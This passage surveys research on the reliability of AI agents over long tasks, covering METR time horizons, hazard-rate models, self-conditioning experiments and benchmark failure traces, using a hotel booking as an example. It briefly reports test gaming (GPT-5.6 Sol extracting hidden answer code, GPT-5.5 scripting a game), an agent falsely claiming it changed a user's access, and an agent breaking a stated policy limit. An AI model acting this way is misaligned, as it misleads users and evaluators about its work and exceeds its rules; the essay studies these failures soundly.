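All of these numbers are rough at the top end. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks, that many of their human times are guesses, and that the best models now complete most of the tasks in the test. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The new set of tasks extends to longer ones, but Faisal notes that most of its human times are also estimates.

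The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's evidence for the speed of progress is stronger than its evidence for the length of the horizons.

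Cheating also makes a model's horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

Horizons on messier work can be far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Naam (2026), compares 80% horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal work with METR-style estimates for models of the same ability. The METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam extrapolated the METR-style figures from another index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the extrapolation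 alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A hotel can use METR's horizons to follow the trend, but they are a bad guide to how long a booking task its agent can handle.

### Is there a half-life?

The shape of METR's curve might also reveal something about how agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple explanation in which an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant for each minute the task would take a human. The hazard rate is the agent's chance of failing at the next point of a task, given that it hasn't failed yet. A constant hazard rate gives the *p*^n formula again, with minutes in place of steps.

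If an agent's chance of failing in the next minute stays the same throughout a task (a constant hazard), the agent has a half-life. An agent that completes half of the tasks that take an hour will complete a quarter of those that take two hours and an eighth of those that take three. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it has a 25% chance of getting through both.

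The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches of work, its chance of completing all three is 0.8³, or 51%. The exact ratio is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), which is 0.32. Similarly, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

Ord compared this with METR's data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. Its horizons were 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. By eye, Ord's curve fitted the results for several models about as well as METR's did, with one adjustable number instead of two, but the essay includes no formal test of the fit.

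People's success rate fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would have them completing 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. (Ord gives the predicted rate as 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.) Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the average might combine people of different ability.

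### Ord's change of mind

By February 2026, Ord had dropped the constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord credits the change to an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a slightly more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution:

chance of success = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

λ sets the scale, and k sets how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the one Ord first proposed. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every model, typically about 0.6. For people it was about 0.37. Ord wasn't much impressed by the better fit, because a curve with an extra adjustable number will always fit at least as well. He was more impressed that k was below 1 for every model.

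The table shows what these values of k imply for agents or people with the same 50% horizon.

| k | Success on tasks a tenth as long | Success on tasks four times as long | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 6% | 32% |
| 0.6 (typical agent) | 84% | 20% | 15% |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 31% | 5% |

For agents with the same horizon, a lower k means fewer failures on tasks longer than the horizon and more failures on shorter ones. On a task that takes a person ten minutes, an agent with a 12-hour horizon fails about once in 100 attempts if the hazard is constant, but about once in 20 if k is 0.6. This difference matters more than the horizon to a business that hands over hundreds of short jobs a week.

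The data are weakest for the 99% horizon. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, but Ord notes that their estimates of this horizon can differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't report one, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

Even the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons is uncertain. GPT-5's was 0.18, well below a third and close to what k = 0.6 implies. But METR (2026) found that its curve is very sensitive to how models do on the easiest tasks, and that this sensitivity tends to flatten the curve. Reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Together, the largest of these changes would triple the ratio.

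### Why one curve can't settle it

Even if everyone agreed on the curve, Ord's new title would still be too strong, because the curve compares different tasks, some harder than others.

The failure rate across a mix of tasks can fall over time even if each task's own rate stays constant, because hard tasks tend to fail sooner. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in every hour of work, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Out of 100 attempts, 30 fail in the first hour, 5 on easy tasks and 25 on hard ones. The remaining 70 consist of 45 easy tasks and 25 hard ones, so about 17 fail in the second hour, which is 24%. By the third hour, hard tasks make up an even smaller share, and the rate falls to 19%.

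Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. For any curve of METR's form with β at or below 1, some mixture of tasks, each with a constant hazard, produces exactly that curve. If β is below 1, a mixture of tasks with rising hazards can also produce it, and so can a mixture of tasks with falling hazards. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these mixtures, because they all produce the same curve.

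For Weibull curves, Hamilton's fitted k is only a lower limit on the k within each task. A fitted value of 0.6 is compatible with a true value of 0.6, 1 or 2. Zhao also simulated tasks of mixed difficulty, each with a constant hazard (k = 1), and a Weibull fit to the results gave a k of 0.53. An analyst who didn't know how the data were simulated would have concluded that the hazard was falling.

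A curve of METR's form has β at or below 1 exactly when its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. For GPT-5's published horizons, the ratio is 0.18, well under that limit. But Zhao's own fit to METR's older data gives GPT-5 a β of 1.11, and in Zhao's framework only a rising hazard can produce a curve with β above 1. The result of the check therefore depends on the fit, but neither result shows that the hazard falls.

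Ord noted this difficulty in a footnote to the 2025 half-life essay, where he wrote that averaging tasks with different constant hazards would make the overall hazard appear to decline. The 2026 piece doesn't discuss this effect.

The curve is still useful for forecasting. If an agent completes 20% of the tasks at some length, it should complete about 20% of similar new tasks, whatever the reason for its failures. But the curve is not evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail after the first hour, or that a supervisor should watch the beginning of a task more closely than the end.

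### What a second run adds

Running each task more than once shows how much an agent's success rate differs from task to task, as it did on ShellBench. METR found a similar mix when it tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

With this information, it becomes possible to ask about the hazard. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. Now suppose instead that all tasks are equally hard and that the hazard really does fall, from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second. The agent again completes 70% and 53%, so one run per task can't distinguish the two explanations. But look at how often it passes the same one-hour task twice:

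- If tasks differ and hazards are constant, the chance is the average of 0.9² and 0.5², which is 53%.
- If tasks are alike and the hazard falls, the chance is 0.7², which is 49%.

If the hazard is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to pass a one-hour task twice as to pass a two-hour task once, because both involve two hours of work at the same hazard. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, the second hour of a long task is safer than another first hour, so the agent is more likely to pass the long task. It is more likely to pass the two short runs if the hazard rises.

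Zhao applied a version of this comparison to METR's published runs. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. The basic analysis pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten leading models in the newer data, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks whose human times METR had measured. The claim that the hazard falls has lost its main support, and the evidence that it rises is still weak because it depends on which tasks are included.

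Repeated runs also don't test the comparison's assumption that the first hour of a two-hour task is equivalent to a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption, and it could easily be wrong. A hotel might ask one agent to move Dana's booking and another to rearrange a wedding party of 60. The second agent has a longer email to read and more bookings to search from the start. It may fail more often because its early steps are harder, even if the risk doesn't grow as the work proceeds.

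Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give another reason to doubt that the time a task takes a person closely tracks its difficulty for an agent. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Extending an agent's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

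Zhao proves that results recorded only at the end of each task usually can't show that the prefix assumption has failed, however many times an agent repeats the task. If longer tasks make their own early steps harder, success falls with length, but a rising hazard, meaning a risk of error that grows as a task goes on, can explain that fall equally well. Zhao found that the assumption failed in controlled experiments on two open models. Testing it requires tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps, and a record of whether the agent's work is still correct at the end of those steps.

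## Do agents make more errors as a task goes on?

In controlled experiments, language models make more errors as a task gets longer, even when each step is as simple as the first. Their own earlier mistakes and having more items to track can both make new errors more likely. It is less clear how much this affects agents in real services, where longer jobs usually contain harder steps too.

### The running sum

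Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its value, adds it to the running total and writes the new total. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "river" (−7), the correct answers are 12 and then 5.

The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. That implies an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn or less.

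Models stayed almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers they were given, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

A single wrong total would make all the later totals wrong, so Sinha and colleagues also scored each update separately. If the model writes 6 instead of 5 and the next word is worth 30, 36 counts as a correct update. Even by this measure, accuracy fell as the turns went on.

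### Self-conditioning

The fall in accuracy could come from the context getting longer with every turn, from the model's own mistakes building up in it, or from both. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues edited conversation histories of the same length so that a chosen share of the past answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Any drop when every past answer is right comes from the length of the context, and any further drop when past answers are wrong comes from the errors.

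Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with a perfect history, and it fell further as the share of planted errors in that history rose. This further drop reflects self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors after its own earlier errors appear in its context.

Larger models mostly overcame the first problem. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because language models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text. When a conversation is full of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a plausible continuation, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

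Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. It may also be because the harness removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approached each turn afresh. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

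Most leading agents now reason before they act, so the strong self-conditioning seen in the running-sum task may not apply to them. But the test of reasoning models covered only the Qwen3 family, and mistakes can also persist in less direct ways. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed attempts from three tests of agents and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. In one, an agent on a simulated shopping site kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The agent could equally have been sticking to a bad plan, so these percentages are weak evidence. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) describes a better-controlled experiment, in which errors planted in long written answers again showed that earlier mistakes and length have separate effects.

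### How many steps can a reasoning model manage?

Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and measured the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. In 2025, the limit was 2,176 steps for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 failed beyond six steps.

Newer experiments use different tasks, so their counts don't continue this series. The experiment closest to an agent's work is in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026). Pai and Xian had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a procedure that turns a message into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next, much as the hotel's agent has to carry Dana's customer ID.

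Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 were exactly right. If every call were equally likely to go wrong, accuracy would be about 99.75% per call. Another 71 runs never produced an answer, although these include some development runs that the researchers stopped. Nearly half of the 71 ended within the first 24 calls, so the failures were not concentrated late in the task.

Whether the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning in its context made the biggest difference, and success collapsed when it didn't. Qwen3 models did well without their earlier reasoning, but they had been trained to work that way. Reasoning helps on long tasks only if the harness handles it the way the model was trained to use it.

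### The same steps in a longer task

The running sum results show that accuracy falls within a task, but not whether early steps are harder when the task is longer. Zhao tested this directly in four experiments, fixing the design and main analyses in advance.

Each problem gives the model a starting number and two lists. At each step, the model multiplies its current number by the next entry in the first list and adds the next entry in the second. A 24-step problem is the first half of a 48-step one, so the correct answers for the first 24 steps are the same. Each experiment used 100 new problems and ran each one eight times at each length. The models could reason before answering.

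| Experiment | Model | Lengths compared | Drop in success on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, more random output | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points |
| Breakdown of causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

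In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. The extra errors were mostly near the end of those 24 steps. With the recommended settings, the chance of an error in steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the 24-step task and 13.4% in the 48-step task.

A longer task has longer lists in its prompt, and the model has to find the right entry in them. To isolate this effect, Zhao gave the model 48-entry lists but asked for only the first 24 answers. The longer lists alone lowered success by 11.5 points. The total drop was smaller, at 9.5 points, because an extra sentence in the instructions seems to have helped the model slightly. Asking for more steps made a difference of only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists lowered success by 16.9 points, about half of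 the total drop, and asking for more steps lowered it by another 11.4 points, partly because some runs gave no readable answer.

The longer lists added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far fewer than a hotel's inbox would contain. They also led the model to write 42% more text, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it was struggling to find entries in a longer list or losing track during longer reasoning.

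Zhao's data also show that, for at least some problems, the second half of a run was riskier than the first. If it were no riskier, a model that got through the first half 80% of the time would get through both halves at least 64% of the time. Success rates fell below the minimum calculated this way by an average of 50 to 63 points for Qwen3-8B and by 13 points for gpt-oss-20b.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct number, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task, so the later steps were not harder in themselves. *LEAD* (2026) reports a similar result for long puzzles, where separating the steps helped more than shortening the context. But a fresh start helps only if the starting number is right, and an agent halfway through a workflow may not be able to verify that.

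These are strong experiments on a narrow task. Both models are small and were given the whole problem at the start, whereas an agent usually finds out what it has to do as it goes. Nobody has shown that "step 24" of a calculation corresponds to any particular point in a booking change.

### More text or more items?

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested whether the main problem is the length of the text or the number of items in it. Deleting text the agent doesn't need would help much less if the main problem were the number of items. The study gave 16 models up to 2,000 items at once, in tasks such as counting the positive film reviews in a list. It used only items that every model had judged correctly when shown them one at a time.

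Success fell slowly at first, then noticeably above 200 items, and to below 20% at 2,000. This doesn't prove that models judge each item less accurately in a longer list, because an exact count requires almost every judgement to be right. A constant error rate of one in 1,000 would put at least one error in 63% of lists of 1,000 items.

To test the effect of text length, Chen and colleagues padded the items with irrelevant sentences, which raised their average length from 136 tokens to 326. Success barely changed when the number of items stayed the same. The experiment left out the most expensive models, but for the others, the number of items clearly mattered more than the amount of text.

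Irrelevant text is sometimes harmful, though. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers, or flag the record as a duplicate if the code had appeared before. Serval scored each job separately over 20 runs.

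The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, and its copying and adding got at most slightly worse. Only its duplicate check clearly deteriorated, from about 0.2% errors per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. It got no worse at recognising codes from five or 40 records earlier, but it struggled with codes from 150 or more records back, which can only come up late in the ledger. It also wrongly flagged more new records as duplicates, rising from 1 of 3,860 to 39 of 3,740.

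Then Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The added text made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100, but the count was wrong in all 20 runs. Adding a list of the codes already seen to the prompt reduced duplicate errors but also made the count wrong in every run.

### Larger inboxes and longer tool lists

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) comes closer to the hotel's situation. The researchers took 15 tasks from Toolathlon, the test with 32 applications, and built local copies of the services, including email, Google Calendar, an online shop and several databases. They kept each instruction the same but varied how much data the services held. For example, a task might ask the agent to put a student's exams in a spreadsheet, and the larger versions would have more courses, announcements and emails to search. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

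| Data in the services, in tokens | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 96.0 | 72.0 | 78.7 |
| 32,000 | 84.0 | 60.0 | 61.3 |
| 64,000 | 65.3 | 52.0 | 45.3 |
| 128,000 | 34.0 | 38.7 | 10.7 |
| 256,000 | 14.7 | 21.3 | 6.7 |

These models are about a year old, so the percentages probably understate what current agents can do. The drop is still striking, because no one could tell from the instruction alone that one version was so much harder than another.

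Zeng and colleagues attribute the fall to the growing context, but their design doesn't isolate its effect. When a student has more courses, the agent has more exams to find as well as more text to read. The largest versions also exceeded the context windows of some models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which then lost the earliest part of the conversation.

Once the data passed about 96,000 tokens, most agents stopped making more tool calls, even though there was more to read. In one run, an agent fetched the first 100 products in a shop, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Code can keep tool results out of the context. When GPT-5.2 could write programs that called the tools and returned only the final result, its success at 128,000 tokens rose from 38.7% to 49.3%. That was still far below its 72% on the smallest versions, so a crowded context was probably only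 part of the problem.

Text that the agent doesn't have to work through seems to matter less. *OfficePrism* (2026), a test of office work, gave four models the same tasks with either 158 or 898 tools to choose from. When every tool's description was loaded, the larger set almost quadrupled the tokens processed per task, from 294,000 to 1,144,000, but accuracy fell by only 5.1 percentage points. When the models instead searched for the tools they needed, the number of tokens barely grew, but accuracy still fell by 3.1 points. Most of the loss may therefore come from having more tools to choose from.

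Accuracy also depends on what the text contains. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), agents were less accurate when they had to extract an answer from dense records of tool results, even when the total length was the same. A hotel's agent faces this problem if its booking system returns every field of every reservation when the agent needs only one price.

### What carries over to services?

The model's own answers are the only record of the running total and Serval's count. Dana's booking is also recorded in the booking system, so the agent can reopen it after changing the dates and check what the system saved.

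Serval tested how much such a record could help. In 20 runs, Serval secretly replaced the model's count with one that was 10 too high. The model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later record came with a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. A service can provide such a reminder, but usually only if the agent asks for it.

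Agents can also notice some errors as they happen. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, reports that agents recovered from most failed tool calls within the same run. In the synthetic sums, the model gets no sign that it has made a mistake. The same is true when a service accepts a wrong value, such as the $54 refund.

Seeing a failed tool call can lead a model to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes tests in which six small models had a failed call and its error message in their context. In 19% of cases they wrote exactly the same call again, though they had never chosen it before seeing it fail. Most of the effect came from having the call there to copy, and the error message itself had little influence. This looks very much like self-conditioning. Larger models may well do better.

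Tests of longer work with more capable models have had mixed results. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), agents were less accurate later in a series of linked questions about data. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) had models write code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. GPT-6 Astra, one of the latest models, scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage chains as on short ones, though its score fell less in the Codex harness. In both tests, the longer tasks may simply be harder.

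In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks for agents working with websites, databases, operating systems and robots. Planning errors and forgotten information accounted for a larger share of failures as the tasks got longer. But the added steps also gave the agents more to plan, so this study, too, doesn't show that agents are more likely to get the same step wrong later in a task.

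*EmailBench* (2026), which tested work closer to the hotel's, found that the first tool call ran successfully in every attempt, while success across all calls ranged from 92.1% to 99.7%, depending on the model. This is only a hint that errors increase during a task. An agent's first call is often a simple search, and later ones make changes, so the difference may have nothing to do with how long the agent had been working.

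The best counterexample is *StoreBench* (2026), in which agents ran a simulated online shop. Six of seven models scored higher over a full simulated year than on short tasks, and four scored above 0.96 out of 1. They had up to 12 operations a day for 365 days, far more than in most tests. The scores show that a long run needn't end in collapse when the work comes in similar daily portions and the shop keeps the records. They don't show that agents improve with time, because the year-long run used a different harness, which summarised old conversation, and left out the sudden problems scripted into the short tasks.

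None of these service tests repeats the same operation early and late in a run while keeping everything else equal. Serval's duplicate check is probably the most relevant warning for a hotel. If an agent handles a whole day's refunds in one session and relies on memory to tell whether it has already paid Dana, it has more and more earlier refunds to confuse with hers. If it looks up her payment each time, as in step 14 of her booking change, it doesn't need to remember.

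## Which errors end a workflow?

Most failed workflows end with a normal closing message rather than a crash, but the agent has left a wrong value in one of the services, skipped a change or made one that nobody wanted. The mistake can happen anywhere from the first tool call to the final check. When there are several, it is often hard to tell which one caused the failure.

### Two tests with published traces

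Much of the evidence comes from two tests whose designers published traces, or step-by-step records, of failed attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a test with 507 tasks from online retail, travel, car insurance and two companies' internal help desks. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, who reveals some facts only when asked. The agent must also follow a written policy, which is almost 3,700 words long for the travel tasks. Software grades the final state, and an attempt fails if any change is wrong, missing or extra.

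Each model tried each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall completion rate, 66.5%, but it completed only half of its attempts at the travel tasks, which are the closest to Dana's booking change. GPT-5.4 completed 68.1% of its attempts at those tasks.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests agents that see a desktop computer through screenshots and can also write code. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. They use ordinary desktop programs and 31 websites hosted by the researchers, including stand-ins for email, banking and team chat. Some tasks send the agent new messages while it is working, and others require it to ask the user for something missing. The graders check the final state of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints.

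Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the original tests in June, passing every checkpoint in 20.6% of tasks and scoring 54.8% with partial credit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes.

Newer models score much higher. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% under strict grading and 77.9% with partial credit, although Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for that run. The OSWorld traces below come from older models, so they are better evidence of how agents fail than of how often the latest models fail.

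### Wrong arguments and misread responses

A workflow can go wrong at the first tool call. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on the limits of agents, one of which sorts faulty tool use into seven types: wrong argument values, wrong argument names, wrong data types, invented functions, badly formatted output, repeated calls and too few calls. A service will usually reject an invented function or a misnamed argument, which gives the agent a chance to correct the call, but a wrong value can pass unnoticed, as the $54 refund does.

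A wrong identifier can also produce a response that looks like an answer. In one Thinkingbox trace, a customer asks about a support ticket, and the agent searches for it using her email address. The ticket system requires a numeric user ID, so it returns an empty list. The agent tries again with the right ID and finds the ticket, but a less careful agent might have told the customer that she had no tickets. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which classifies 25 cases of agent behaviour, GPT-4o passed the wrong type of identifier from one tool to another, and Kimi and Claude Sonnet models treated a single "not found" response as final.

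Agents also invent arguments. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study in which models tended to make up a plausible value when users left out information that a tool needed, instead of asking for it. If Dana had written only that she wanted to come "later in June", an agent could pick 19 June, find a free room and move her booking without any service returning an error. The usual explanation is that models learn to predict likely text, which includes plausible dates.

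After a correct call, the agent still has to find the right fact in the response. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting work, calls a failure to do this "tool output misinterpretation", a category that also covers misunderstanding error and status messages. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists incorrect retrieval from complex tool outputs as one of four classes of error. It tested small open models with reasoning turned off, so its results are weak evidence of how often leading agents make this mistake.

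In an *OSWORLD 2.0* task, the agent has to file an expense claim for a four-night hotel stay. The emailed receipt lists $1,846.00 for the nights, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38 before the total of $2,353.99. An agent could easily claim the first large number, which would leave the employee about $508 short, and the claim would contain no obvious error for the expense system to reject. The hotel's booking system could cause a similar mistake by returning the old price, the new price and the fee together.

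### Carrying on after a failed call

When a call fails, nothing in the agent loop forces the agent to deal with the error message.

In another Thinkingbox trace, an employee named Daniel has been promoted and needs to edit records in an admin panel where he has read-only access. The agent confirms his new role and current access, then asks the access system to grant the higher level. The system returns an error saying that Daniel already has access to this application. The agent then tells Daniel, "I've updated your access accordingly," although his access has not changed. It should have removed the old permission, granted and checked the new one, and recorded the change in a support ticket.

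The error message is partly to blame, since someone could read it to mean that nothing was left to do. But the agent had looked up Daniel's permission one call earlier and seen that it was read-only, so it had enough information to understand the message.

Claude Opus 5 made an average of 10.4 calls per attempt in Thinkingbox, and about one in six (1.7) returned an error. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, fewer than one in 100 of GPT-5's calls failed. Thinkingbox's services enforce business rules, which may explain much of the difference. Claude Opus 5 still completed two-thirds of its attempts, so it must often recover from errors.

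At step 11, the hotel's booking system might refuse to change the dates. If the agent carries on to the refund anyway, Dana receives $45 for a change that never happened, along with an email confirming a room she doesn't have.

### Losing a constraint between services

Agents also lose information that they have read correctly. In another *OSWORLD 2.0* task, the agent has to fill in a company's purchase orders according to rules that a manager has posted in a team chat. While the agent works, the manager overrides an earlier rule and later changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents often kept following the rules they had read first, and once an early decision had become part of the plan, they often didn't change it in response to later evidence.

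An agent can lose a detail even when nothing changes. In the expense task, one agent worked for 493 steps across five applications. It read the company's account codes at step 9 and was still filling in the form that needed them at step 290. The finished claim earned 76% of the available credit, with small errors in the locations for the daily allowance and a few images missing from the attachments. The XLANG researchers think agents forget such details because they keep them only in their own compressed reasoning, which can drop something from the first few steps before the agent needs it. On a smaller scale, the agent could forget Dana's $15 fee between reading it at step 7 and using it at step 10.

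An agent can break a rule even after it has found the facts that should stop it. In a Thinkingbox insurance task, Maria asks for more time to pay a $210 bill. The policy allows a customer of her type two such arrangements in 12 months. The agent looks up her history, writes "2 prior arrangements in 12 months" in a support ticket and then grants a third. Every call runs without an error. The published trace leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning, so we can't tell whether it had forgotten the limit or never compared it with Maria's record. *AgentAbstain* describes a related pattern called "half-acknowledgment", in which an agent identifies a constraint and then finds a reason to go ahead anyway.

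### Acting on an old screen

An agent that works from screenshots can miss its target because the screen can change between the screenshot and the click. In one *OSWORLD 2.0* task, a user wants to reserve a suite at a Paris hotel, but a promotional pop-up keeps moving around the page. The agent takes a screenshot and locates the close button, but the pop-up has moved by the time it clicks. Its second attempt fails the same way. The agent understands the page, and reasoning longer about each screenshot only gives the pop-up more time to move.

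Claude Opus 4.7 overcame this problem in its attempt, getting past the same pop-up and reaching the checkout. Faster agents should also miss less often. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on *OSWORLD 2.0* in simulations that account for delays and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

Only six of the 108 tasks involve a continuously changing screen, so this error can't explain most of the failures. Passing one of these tasks also doesn't necessarily show that an agent can keep up with a changing screen. In one, the agent has to play the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser, and GPT-5.5 reached a passing score by injecting a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys for it.

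Agents that use APIs can also act on old information. The room that was free at step 8 of Dana's request may be taken by step 11. A booking system would normally refuse the change, which gives the agent more information than a click on an empty part of a web page does.

### Missing changes and missing checks

Near the end of a workflow, the agent can fail by skipping a required step. Sarah's ticket was about a parcel that was marked as delivered but had never arrived. The agent found the ticket and told her it was still open. She replied, "Thanks, that solves it," and the conversation ended. The agent had made no changes, although the shop's policy required it to put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated.

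Sarah had asked only about the status of her ticket, so she had no reason to notice the omission. Such errors are easy to make, probably because the missing step comes from the company's rules and not from the customer's request. Dana's email doesn't mention the staff calendar either. Agents can also omit things the user did ask for. In ShellBench's dinner task, most failed notes left out the source files.

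The agent's last chance to catch a mistake is to check the result before it stops. In another retail trace, a $745 stand mixer is still at a distribution centre 15 days after its delivery date. The agent opens a support ticket, marks it as solved while the parcel is still missing, and ends with the fragment "In the meantime?" Rereading the ticket would have shown that it was marked as solved but contained no solution.

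The XLANG researchers divided traces into blocks of five steps and classified what the agent was doing in each. Verification accounted for 9.8% of the activity, and recovering from errors and repairing them accounted for less than 7% for every model. These agents failed most of their tasks, so the low figure for repair probably doesn't mean that they made few mistakes. The traces also include errors that an agent noticed and left alone.

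### What the Thinkingbox counts measure

Li, Ko and colleagues put every failed attempt into one of four categories. The shares below are averages across 14 models.

| Category | Share of failures | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | 79.9% | Didn't recover from a failed call, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup |
| Wrong state update | 10.3% | Made a change that left the wrong result |
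| Incomplete user resolution | 7.0% | Ended with an incomplete, contradictory or premature reply |
| No state-changing action | 2.9% | Looked up information but never made a required change |

The first row's category, which accounts for four-fifths of failures, covers much more than badly written calls. It includes the failure of Daniel's agent, which wrote a valid call but ignored the response.

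An attempt's category also depends on the order in which the researchers' software applies its rules. The software checks first for an unrecovered tool problem, then for a missing action, then for an incomplete reply, and it counts an attempt as a wrong update only if none of these applies. If the hotel's agent gives up on a failed calendar search and also refunds the wrong amount, the software files the attempt under tool usage, even though the wrong refund costs more. The 79.9% is therefore the share of failures that contain an unrecovered tool problem, which may not have caused the failure. Li, Ko and colleagues describe the categories as observable diagnostics, not unique causes.

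Their second analysis covers 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models and records every error in the final databases, so one attempt can count several times. There was a wrong value in 77.6% of the failed attempts, an unintended extra record or change in 43.3%, and a missing one in 25.4%. Wrong and missing changes are far more common than the 10.3% and 2.9% in the table suggest. Many of them follow from an earlier tool problem, as Daniel's missing permission did, but they affect the customer whatever their cause.

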